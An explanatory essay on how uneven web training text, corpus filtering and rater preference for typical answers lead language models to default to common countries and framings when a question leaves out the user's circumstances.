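# How bias in web text shapes what language models treat as relevant

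## How web text becomes an answer, and what makes an answer relevant

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, most of it from the web. Web text gives some countries, people, products and ways of seeing a problem much more room than others, and the models' answers inherit part of that imbalance. The effect matters most when a question leaves out a fact on which the answer depends. Suppose a user types "unemployment insurance and its coverage" and names no country. (The phrase comes from Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, an audit, meaning a study that sends many controlled questions to finished models and looks for patterns in the answers.)

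The right answer depends on the country, because national law determines who qualifies for unemployment benefits, how much they get and for how long. In the United States, it also depends on the state. "Coverage" could mean which workers the scheme includes or what share of a lost wage it replaces. The user may have just lost a job or may be writing an essay. Wang and Suresh say a model can ask which country the user means, compare several, keep to general principles, or pick one country and answer for it. Picking one gives the most usable answer if the pick is right. If it is wrong, someone in Germany gets an accurate account of American rules and may not be able to tell from the text that those rules don't apply to them.

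Researchers call such a question underspecified because its right answer depends on facts about the user that the user has not given. A model that does not ask for those facts gives a default answer.

### From web page to answer

Developers start with a training corpus, the collection of text from which the model learns. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model takes in a stretch of that text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy, the average over the corpus of

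−log P(next token | the tokens before it).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens, a model keeps the penalty low by matching the patterns in the text.

Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that a good language model is by definition one whose probabilities match those of human writing, and that the penalty does not distinguish what is true by definition from what is merely common. So if English text follows "unemployment insurance" with American agencies more often than with Irish ones, a model that favors the American agencies is a better language model. Resnik points out that models also link words that never occur together, because both occur near some third word, so a model's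 preference for American institutions need not come from any particular page.

The companies behind the leading chatbots mostly keep their corpora private, so researchers study open ones. Most of these draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has taken repeated snapshots of the web since the late 2000s. According to Wang and Suresh, FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens of English filtered from 96 of those snapshots. RefinedWeb, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is also a filtered version of Common Crawl. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, adds scientific papers, code, books and social media to its web pages, and the Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, combines 22 sources. Companies have released only a few details about the data behind commercial models. Meta, for example, disclosed that text in languages other than English made up about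 8 percent of the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train its Llama 3 models.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the phrase about unemployment insurance, it might continue with the rest of a table of contents or with a news story. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers first train it on example conversations. People or other models then rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Post-training can strengthen or weaken the model's tendency to assume a particular country. Raters may favor answers that assume their own country, but developers can also reward the model for asking which country the user means.

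Resnik doubts that post-training removes the biases models learn in pretraining, and cites work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which models that described African Americans favorably still showed prejudice against African American dialect. This is good evidence that post-training can correct overt bias while leaving covert bias in place. Resnik also makes a wider claim, that no repair can succeed while the systems remain language models. The position paper argues this from principle, which leaves open how much of any particular bias survives.

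Many chatbots now also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, often by live web search, and gives them to the model before it answers. The model usually writes the search terms, and it has to guess the country before it can search for that country's rules. It may therefore still miss the web's good pages on German unemployment insurance.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three research agents, programs that search many times and then write a long report. The researchers took complete research questions and removed the scope (a place, a period, a population), blurred the technical terms, or dropped the user's stated preferences. When they did all three, a smaller share of the agents' search words came from the user's question. In most cases, a larger share could not be traced to the question, earlier searches, or the documents already found.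 Wen and colleagues interpret those untraceable words as knowledge from training. The measure is indirect, but it fits their other results. The reports served the original question less well, while their citations supported their claims about as often as before. Most runs showed no sign that the agent had detected missing information. When an agent did state an assumption and continue, the loss in quality was usually larger, perhaps because those questions were the vaguest.

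In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put real users' questions to three chatbots and found that turning on live search did not lower the overall share of answers that assumed an American setting, although one chatbot improved.

A finished answer therefore depends on several layers. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) lists the corpus, the later tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), the application around the model and the conversation itself. Any of them can add or remove a slant.

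### Framing, agenda-setting and reporting bias

Exposure, meaning how often a person, place, product or idea appears in the corpus, is the easiest part of the imbalance to count. But two texts can give a subject the same space and still leave readers with different conclusions. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting certain parts of a matter and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. For example, an entirely accurate article on unemployment insurance can point readers towards stricter checks if it dwells on false claims, or towards larger payments if it dwells on families between jobs.

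Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72 percent chose the safe program over a gamble when told that it would save 200 people, but 22 percent chose it when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome.

What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. According to Entman, American news before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later, and left out a negotiated settlement between Iraq and Kuwait. A researcher who tallied favorable and unfavorable statements about the two remedies would have found plenty of disagreement but missed the omission. Entman cautions that a frame in a text may not affect its audience, because salience also depends on what readers already know and believe.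 Similarly, a high count in a corpus shows that a language model was exposed to a frame, but the effect on the model's behavior still has to be measured.

Agenda-setting concerns which subjects people think about in the first place. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the replies with the news those voters could have seen. The issues that got the most coverage were very largely the ones that voters called important. (A match of this kind cannot settle the direction of influence by itself, since editors also follow their readers.)

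Both ideas concern the effect of text on an audience, while reporting bias concerns the gap between text and the world. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described it in 2013 as a problem for programs that try to learn facts by reading. People write about what is unusual and skip what everyone knows, so how often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens; web text, for example, mentions people murdering more often than blinking.

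*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people don't omit details from their requests at random, and often leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, someone in Munich may not think to mention Germany. A writer who never mentions the United States on a page for American claimants presumably omits it for the same reason, so a lot of American material can reach a model without any indication of where it applies.

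### On the topic, or of use to the user

An account of American benefits is about unemployment insurance, but whether it is relevant depends on what "relevant" means. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have argued over this since the 1950s. Saracevic (2007) reviews that argument and treats relevance as a relation between information and something else, with the kinds of relevance differing in what that something is. Topical relevance relates a document to the subject of a query. Situational relevance, or utility, relates it to the task or problem the person faces. The American account is topically relevant but not useful to the reader in Munich.

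Search engines developed around topical relevance because it is practical to judge. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) notes that an annotator can tell from a query and a document whether they share a subject, but usefulness depends on context the annotator cannot see. The tutorial also notes that search results now often go to a language model that writes the answer, rather than to a person scanning a list. A person in Munich would skip American links in a list, but can't as easily skip the American material once a model has merged it into a few paragraphs.

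Scholars have disagreed about whether information must be on topic to be useful. On one view, which Saracevic reports from Dagobert Soergel, information has to be on topic before it can suit the user, and has to suit the user before it can be useful. Others hold that information can be useful even when it is entirely off topic. Chatbots that keep a record of past conversations give the second view some support. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,936 requests, such as "Recommend a good workout routine for me" and a request for reliable mobile carriers, where the right reply depends on a fact about the user, such as age or country, found in an earlier conversation on another subject. Retrieval systems that rank old conversations by their similarity to the new request mostly miss that fact. On the 895 hardest requests, one standard system placed a conversation containing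 the fact among its top five results less than 1 percent of the time. Okite and colleagues made the test hard by choosing the least similar useful conversations and the most similar useless ones, so the figure does not estimate how often systems fail in everyday use, but it does show that a system can have the fact stored and still give the default answer.

Underspecified questions are common, at least in the sets that researchers use to compare models. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five such sets and had a model sort them. About 18 percent lacked information essential to any answer ("What is the best team in the league?"), and 76 percent were open-ended enough to allow many good answers. Three models all classified 1,881 of the queries, just over half, as needing more context. The researchers then invented plausible details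 about the user and compared models with and without them. Without the details, human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 percent to 40. The judges preferred GPT-4o by 53 percent to 33 when both they and the models had the details. These models are old now, but the difficulty comes from the questions, because there may be no fact about which answer is better until we know who is asking.

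### Distorted compared with what

To call an answer biased is to compare it with something. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that people usually leave out what the bias is relative to. The omission matters here because studies of language models use at least four reference points: real-world statistics, public opinion, the user's own situation and the corpus itself.

A chatbot that answers the unemployment question with American rules is faithful to its corpus if most English pages on the subject are American. But the answer greatly overrepresents the United States relative to its share of the world's population, which is about 4 percent. The excess would be smaller relative to the people who type English questions into chatbots, so even the statistical comparison requires a decision about whom to count. The answer may be just what a user in Ohio wanted, but it is useless to the user in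 Munich. Public opinion matters only if the question becomes whether benefits are too generous, and then someone has to choose which country's public to count. A developer can't improve on every measure at once, because an answer covering ten countries would represent the world better but serve the user in Ohio worse.

Some standards also cannot be derived from counts. Resnik gives the example that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which is statistically true. A party guest who relied on that statistic to assume that a woman in a dress was a nurse, and that a man in a suit was not, would still be doing something wrong.

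Murray-Rust and colleagues conclude that no standard exists for much of what language models write, such as fiction, and that it is better to ask what position the text comes from. That seems right for a short story but less so for an answer about unemployment insurance. There, the user's local law provides a standard, and the model's only difficulty is not knowing where the user lives.

The evidence on these questions comes from six kinds of study, which differ in how much of the path from web page to reader they cover.

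| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How uneven text could lead to uneven answers | How large the effect is in a real model |
| Counts of training text | How much space the corpus gives a place, person or idea | Whether answers follow the counts |
| Comparisons of text with answers | Whether exposure and answers vary together | Whether exposure is the cause |
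| Training experiments | What changes in a model when researchers change its text | Whether a much larger commercial model would react alike |
| Audits of deployed chatbots | What users who ask a given question receive | Which layer, from corpus to hidden instructions, produced it |
| Experiments on people | Whether slanted answers alter beliefs or choices | Where the slant came from |

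## Why frequent framings become default answers in theory

When a user doesn't specify which country they mean, a language model has to guess based on its training. Theory predicts that pretraining makes the model guess countries in roughly the same proportions as the training text, and that ratings in post-training then shift its guesses further towards the countries that were already common. The first prediction follows from a short mathematical derivation. The second also depends on an assumption about the raters, which researchers have begun to test.

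### Matching the proportions of the text

In an invented example, a phrase about losing a job appears many times in a corpus, and the text after it describes American rules in 60 percent of cases, British rules in 25 percent and Irish rules in 15 percent. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.94, the lowest any split can achieve. A model that assigns equal probability to the three countries has a loss of 1.10. A model that puts 90 percent on the American rules and 5 percent on each of the others has a loss of 1.26 because, compared with the first model, its loss falls less on the American pages than it rises on the rest.

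In general, with p for the distribution of the text and q for the model's distribution,

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and training cannot change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over the text. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions of its training text.

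No real model reaches that minimum, but Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) proved in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that a small shortfall can reduce the variety of the answers only by a limited amount. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is 0.445 for the text in the example (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). The model's probability can differ from the text's by at most the square root of the KL divergence, so with a divergence of 0.01 it must lie between 0.345 and 0.545. Training on cross-entropy therefore doesn't push a model to describe American rules every time, and a well-trained base model should bring up Ireland in about 15 percent of its continuations.

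### A sum over possible users

When a question leaves out the user's circumstances, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the circumstances the user might be in:

P(answer | question) = Σ_c P(answer | question, c) × P(c | question).

Here c is a context, P(answer | question, c) is the probability of the answer in that context, and P(c | question) is the weight of that context given the question. A context can be a country, a purpose, or a framing. If most text on unemployment insurance focuses on false claims, that framing has the largest weight when a user doesn't specify another. The equation holds arithmetically for any model, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to a user.

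Bayes' rule shows where the weights come from:

P(c | question) ∝ P(question | c) × P(c).

In a base model, P(c) starts as the share of training text that comes from context c, and P(question | c) reflects how often text from that context uses the question's words. Neither factor depends on how many users each context has. A government that publishes every rule on its website raises P(c) for its own context more than one that explains its rules in person, regardless of how many people claim benefits from each.

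The wording of a question can make a model's weighting of possible countries more or less accurate. An Irish user who writes "Jobseeker's Benefit" reveals the country. A German who asks in English will probably write "unemployment insurance", the usual American term, which wrongly suggests the United States.

Models also write one token at a time, so they rarely mix contexts in one answer. Once a model has written "In most states", the American context is nearly certain and the rest of the answer follows American rules. The user gets a coherent account of one country without seeing how much probability the model gave to others.

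Under Resnik's proposed definition, an entity is more biased the less its output distribution moves away from the prior when it receives an input. Formally, bias is the inverse of the KL divergence between the output distribution given the input and the distribution without it. A question with little information about the user changes the output distribution little, so the prior largely determines the answer. Adding the words "in Germany" changes the distribution a lot.

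Malaviya and colleagues looked for the prior directly by showing evaluators various invented users and checking whom models' answers suited when the models had no details about the user. The answers seemed to suit users from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic settings best. But human and model evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately. The models had also all been through post-training, so the pattern could come from post-training raters as well as web text.

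### How ratings sharpen the common answer

Finished chatbots often vary much less than their text would suggest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the example of a model that produced the same joke about a flat tire five times out of five when asked for a joke about cars. They attribute part of the problem to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer typical text even when it is no better. Zhang and colleagues write the rating as

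r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

The prompt is x and the answer is y. The rating is r, and r_true is the answer's true value for the task. The base model gives the answer with probability π_ref(y | x), which is a proxy for how typical the answer is. The weight that raters put on typicality is α, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Post-training then looks for a new model π that gets high ratings without moving too far from the base model. It maximizes

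average rating − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the tether to the base model. Developers use the tether because a model without one can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. The best possible π has a known form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives for any reward:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Putting the formula for the rating into this one turns the typicality term into a power of π_ref. The noise is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels, leaving

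π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

If α is zero, answers of equal quality keep the proportions they had in the base model. If α is positive, the power is greater than 1 and the common answers gain at the expense of the rare ones. This effect, called sharpening, is strongest when raters strongly prefer typical answers or when the penalty for moving away from the base model is weak.

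The table applies it to the three countries, assuming the answers are equally good. The last two columns give the chance that an answer matches the user's country. The first of these assumes that users are distributed across the countries in the same proportions as the text, and the second assumes that 30 percent are American, 30 percent British and 40 percent Irish.

| Power | American rules | British rules | Irish rules | Match if users are spread like the text | Match if users are spread 30/30/40 |
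|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 60% | 25% | 15% | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 14% | 5% | 52.8% | 30.5% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 59.8% | 30.0% |

The powers are illustrative. If users' countries are distributed as they are in the text, sharpening makes the average answer more useful, because always guessing the most common country is the best a model can do without asking. Sharpening doesn't have this benefit when users differ from the text. Even when the average improves, Irish users are worse off. They get their own rules 15 percent of the time from the base model but only about once in 4,000 answers at a power of 6. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also shows that, in this theory, even rare answers keep some probability if the base model could give them.

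The table treats each country as a single answer, but the formula applies to each complete answer separately, which can change the result. Suppose six different American answers have 10 percent each and one stock British answer has 25 percent. A power of 2 then gives the British answer 43 percent and the six American answers 41 percent together. Sharpening favors the most repeated wording, which often, but not always, comes from the most common context.

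To test whether raters favor typical text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of answers scored separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured typicality by the average log-probability per token under a base model. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Each extra standard deviation of typicality relative to the other answer raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness score by 42 to 47 percent. In four other sets of ratings, raters preferred the more typical answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those sets, so the preference is not confined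 to human raters.

This is good evidence that ratings and typicality go together, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear and well-organized answer may be both more likely under a base model and more helpful, in which case part of α is a justified preference for clarity. The estimates also cannot be used to calculate the power in the formula for any real chatbot, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and because β depends on the developer.

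### Proportions that a chatbot can describe but not sample

If post-training only sharpens the answers, the original proportions may survive in the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the request "Name a US state." They estimated how often each state appears in web text from RedPajama, an open corpus of about 900 million web documents, and compared the counts with answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. When they asked for one state at a time, 500 times, the models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. The KL divergence of the answers from the corpus frequencies was about 15 for GPT-4.1 and 16 for Claude. When they asked for all the states with a probability for each, the divergence fell to 0.13 and 0.12. Treating every state as equally likely gave 0.44.

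The sizes of the large figures mean little. KL becomes infinite when a state in the corpus never appears among the answers, so the result depends on what replaces the zero. The small figures are more informative, but they have more than one possible explanation. A model may have retained the proportions in its training text, or it may be estimating from California's large population and fame. RedPajama also only stands in for the companies' own corpora, and Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

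Verbalized sampling is a remedy based on this idea, in which the user asks for several answers with their probabilities. The proposed explanation is that sharpening pushes the reply to any prompt towards its most typical form. The typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one familiar joke, while the typical reply to a request for a list of jokes with probabilities is a range of different jokes.

Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as asking directly did. On 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, 100 direct answers covered 10 percent of the right ones on average, while verbalized sampling covered 67 to 71 percent with little loss of accuracy. But asking for an ordinary list covered 64 percent, so most of the gain on these questions came from requesting several answers at once. Verbalized sampling also takes more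 computation, and weaker models sometimes write worse answers when they use it.

For an underspecified question, verbalized sampling could show the user that other countries' rules exist. It would not correct the weight given to each country's rules, because at best it recovers their distribution in the training text. In the example, Irish users would go from almost never seeing their own rules to seeing them in 15 percent of answers, even if Irish users made up 40 percent of the people asking.

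In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a more extreme form of the same gap. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70 and 30. They measured error on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Across five tasks of this kind, the average error was at least 0.43 for each of eight ways of asking for one choice at a time, and 0.03 for two ways of asking for a description.

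The model could easily describe the proportions in those tasks because the instructions stated them. Jang and colleagues also ran a harder test, using 100 questions from American opinion surveys without giving the model the proportions. Its descriptions missed the real results by 0.22 on average. When it answered as 100 simulated respondents, one at a time, the pooled answers missed by 0.46. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, helps little. For some of the preferences they measured, a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

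### Other causes of narrowing, and exceptions

Raters' preference for typical text cannot be the only cause of narrowing, because much of the narrowing happens before any ratings are used. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of training. The score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after training on example conversations and 10.8 percent after training on preferences. After the preference stage, verbalized sampling kept about 67 percent of the base model's variety, compared with 24 percent for direct requests.

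Jang and colleagues report a similar sequence for OLMo-2, another open model. Its average error in matching a requested distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a further stage that rewarded checkable answers. Mistral 7B also got worse, although its makers say its post-training used examples without ratings. Additional training in itself does not seem to be responsible, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code sampled about as well as its base model. The base models also failed some of the tasks, and the comparisons cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

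Several theorists trace narrowing to the reward objective itself. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing the average reward pushes a model towards a single outcome, and the tether to the base model only resists that push. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. When the tether is weak enough, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the base model, so training favors a narrow model that is reliably valid over a varied one that sometimes errs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling without a tether, and that a tether preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. None of these explanations depends on raters preferring typical text. Typicality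 bias adds a direct reason for a model to settle on the answer its base model already favored.

Narrowing is also not universal. Skobelev and colleagues compared answers from four small chatbots, of 2 to 4 billion parameters, with human answers to three large social surveys. They divided the probability that two of a model's answers match by the probability that two human answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. (Sharpening the 60/25/15 example with a power of 2 gives a ratio of about 1.5.) Three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. For programming problems, the researchers instead measured how similar two solutions were in structure. There the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models' solutions varied more than those of human programmers. The researchers also cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that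 training on human ratings reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in general instruction following.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, brought the models closer to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. The cross-entropy argument explains why: the new training text becomes the target, so enough example conversations can replace the web's proportions with their own. Conversations drawn from users in proportion to their numbers would move the weights on contexts from shares of text towards shares of users, while conversations written mainly by one country's contractors could make the weights even more lopsided than the web's. Matching the web's variety doesn't make a model fair to users, because a model that matches the web perfectly still gives the American rules 60 percent.

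Ratings can also change the weights, through the term for true quality. Suppose a base model answers with American rules 60 percent of the time and asks which country the user means 1 percent of the time. Post-training makes the two replies equally likely if raters value the clarifying question more by about 4.1β when the power is 1, or 8.2β when it is 2. Sharpening therefore increases the difference in ratings that an unusual reply needs, but raters can still supply it if they notice that the user didn't name a country and care enough about the omission. Raters who live in the country the model assumed may not notice it.

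### Whether the bias is intrinsic

Resnik builds on the cross-entropy argument to claim that harmful bias is intrinsic to language models and therefore cannot be fixed. To match human text as closely as they do, these models must capture much of what shaped it. That includes stereotypes, nationalism and misinformation as well as grammar and everyday physics, and the training penalty treats them all the same way.

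Resnik compares correcting bias through post-training to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else. Part of the argument is that developers keep the tuned model close to the base model to preserve what it learned in pretraining, which also keeps it close to the base model's biases. The human ratings used in post-training also add the biases of a far smaller group of people, and social norms can change faster than companies release models.

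According to the sharpening formula, loosening the tether (lowering β) does not free a model from its corpus if raters favor typical text. As β grows, the tuned model returns to the proportions of the base model. As β shrinks, it settles on the answer with the highest value of r_true + α log π_ref, so it picks the more common of two equally good answers. But a large enough difference in true quality can still outweigh the corpus, which the balloon comparison does not allow for.

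Critics of early drafts asked how Resnik could know that models do not learn to tell acceptable generalizations from unacceptable ones. Resnik concedes that the paper contains no proof, but puts the burden of proof on those who think models do learn this. He does not accept good behavior as evidence, given the covert prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. That standard is reasonable for hidden prejudice but seems too strict for default answers, where the model's behavior is what helps or harms the user. If a chatbot reliably asks for the country when it matters, the user in Munich gets German rules whatever associations remain inside the model.

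Another objection was that people are biased too. Resnik replies that societies have long experience of human bias and some practice in countering it, whereas nobody knows what to expect from a language model's internal workings. Resnik adds that a model's design, unlike human nature, can be changed. When asked for evidence of harm outside the laboratory, Resnik found surprisingly few systematic studies, but argues that laboratory signs of danger are enough to delay a new drug and should prompt similar caution with language models.

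The most important objection for default answers is that the argument depends on assumptions about how companies build models: one general-purpose model for all users, a huge and largely unselected sample of human text, and no evidence from outside text. Resnik accepts this and says the conclusion could change if the assumptions did. A model that answers the unemployment question without asking which country the user means has to favor one. In principle, a developer can keep it from defaulting to the country most common in web text by selecting the training text, training on conversations from the people who will use the model, or passing along the user's location with the question.

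## What the training text over-reports and leaves out

If a base model reproduces the proportions of its training text, as the theory predicts, those proportions matter. Researchers have measured them in open corpora by counting languages, regions, publishers and descriptions of people.

### Languages and regions

Common Crawl's May 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts (Common Crawl, 2026). FineWeb is an English corpus built from many such snapshots, and its companion, FineWeb2, contains text in more than a thousand other languages. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) covers all 30.9 billion documents in the two corpora. About 5 billion of them belong to FineWeb2, so roughly five in six are in English.

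Many of the English documents are repeats. FineWeb removes duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that Common Crawl visited twenty times can appear twenty times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) removed the repeats from the state media articles in the two corpora. The English articles fell from 79 million to 21 million, but those in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million. Repeats still increase a model's exposure to the repeated text, because it trains on every copy.

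Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5 percent of websites for August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at only 20 percent of web pages. The figures probably differ partly because W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, and many sites have pages in several languages. FineWeb and FineWeb2 together have a higher share of English than either estimate. Mandarin makes up about 2 percent of their documents, while OBDILCI puts Chinese at 19 percent of all web pages. OBDILCI's figure for Chinese on the million most visited sites is under 3 percent, so a crawler that favors popular sites would miss most Chinese pages.

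Among the other languages, the amount of text has little to do with the number of speakers. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that its corpus has five times as many documents in German as in Indonesian, although Indonesia has more than three times as many people as Germany. Li and colleagues list 59.5 million pages in Swedish, which has about 10 million speakers, and 22.1 million pages in Hindi, which has several hundred million speakers.

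Regions are harder to count than languages. Al Ghussin and colleagues looked for clues in each web address, such as a country ending (.de) or a folder for one country's readers (/uk/), and could assign a region to only 25.6 percent of documents. The rate works out to about 19 percent for English and 58 percent for other languages. This method can't distinguish an American page about unemployment insurance on a .com address from a .com page from anywhere else. That probably explains why the largest labeled group is British English, with 1.33 billion documents, rather than American English. The labels are also rough. Even in the most reliable tier, only 41 percent of those the researchers could check matched the region the page declared.

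The differences between regions are too large for labeling errors to explain easily. Oceania has about 45 million people and 719 million documents in English alone, while Central Asia has about 80 million people and about 21 million documents in all languages. Al Ghussin and colleagues divided the text into nearly 6,000 combinations of language and region, such as Arabic from Egypt. In 34 percent of these, one website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 of them, one website supplied every document, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a farm of machine-translated pages. A document count can therefore overstate how well a corpus covers a place.

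### Whose writing the filters keep

Developers discard much of what Common Crawl collects. A typical pipeline identifies the language of each page and drops pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. It may then remove pages that contain words on a blocklist and score the rest with a small model trained on examples of good text. The examples have often come from Wikipedia or from pages that Reddit users linked to.

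The filters used to select training text treat writers unequally. Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, and found that its blocklist disproportionately removed African American English. It also removed non-pornographic text by sex educators and gay writers. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a quality filter over American school newspapers and found that it favored schools in wealthy, educated and urban areas. Lucy and colleagues (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to show that filters systematically exclude some communities and topics. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the last two studies, explains that a filter keeps text similar to the text its developers fitted it to.

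*Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in open corpora newer than C4, and examines 16 newer filters as a possible cause. Text in small languages can also be lost before any filter judges its quality, because language-identification programs are unreliable for dialects and languages with little text. Developers who don't read a language may not notice the loss. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak text in FineWeb2, argues that the checks must come from people who know the language.

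*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual vocabulary that C4 used flagged 61 percent of those that mentioned women and 47 percent of those that mentioned men. It flagged 77 percent of those about transgender people and 49 percent of those about cisgender people. These figures are not removal rates for all writing about women or transgender people. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5 percent) than of those about cisgender people (5.7 percent).

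Two interns on the project read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. Two readers are too few to settle what a corpus should contain, and the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. But at least one filter made a clear error when it mistook medical advice on how to examine a wart for abuse.

Developers still have a good reason to filter, because it makes better models. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared German models trained several times over on a small, high-quality set of documents with models trained once on a larger, less filtered set. The models trained on the smaller set consistently did better, and they were still improving after seven passes. The comparison used tests of general ability, and a model can improve on those even if its training data leaves out people whose writing the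 filter scores low.

### Coverage compared with the world

Causes of death clearly show the gap between what people write about and what happens. *Death: Reality vs. Reported* (Shen et al., 2018) compared the causes of American deaths with those mentioned in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. In 2016, heart disease caused about 30 percent of the deaths studied but received only 2 to 3 percent of the mentions. Terrorism caused less than 0.01 percent of the deaths but received about a third of the mentions.

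Newspapers have reason to focus on attacks, which are newsworthy in a way that most heart attacks aren't. A training corpus is also much broader than two newspapers. It includes hospital websites, patient forums and government statistics that cover heart disease at length, so its gap could be much smaller than the one in the news.

Reporting bias also affects how text describes people. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify sentences about social groups as positive, neutral or negative toward the group. The sentences came from 3 million English documents in Common Crawl. Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative mentions, at over 20 percent. Words such as "supremacist" and "racists" were unusually common near "white". A likely reason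 is that writers seldom mention that someone is white unless race is the subject.

The researchers then removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1 percent of the sentences about each group. The probability of finding "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19 percent of its earlier value. But one of their example candidates for removal is a news report of a racist assault by three white men. Removing such reports makes the descriptions of groups more even, but it also leaves real events out of the text. Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the rebalanced text, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown.

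### State media in large and small languages

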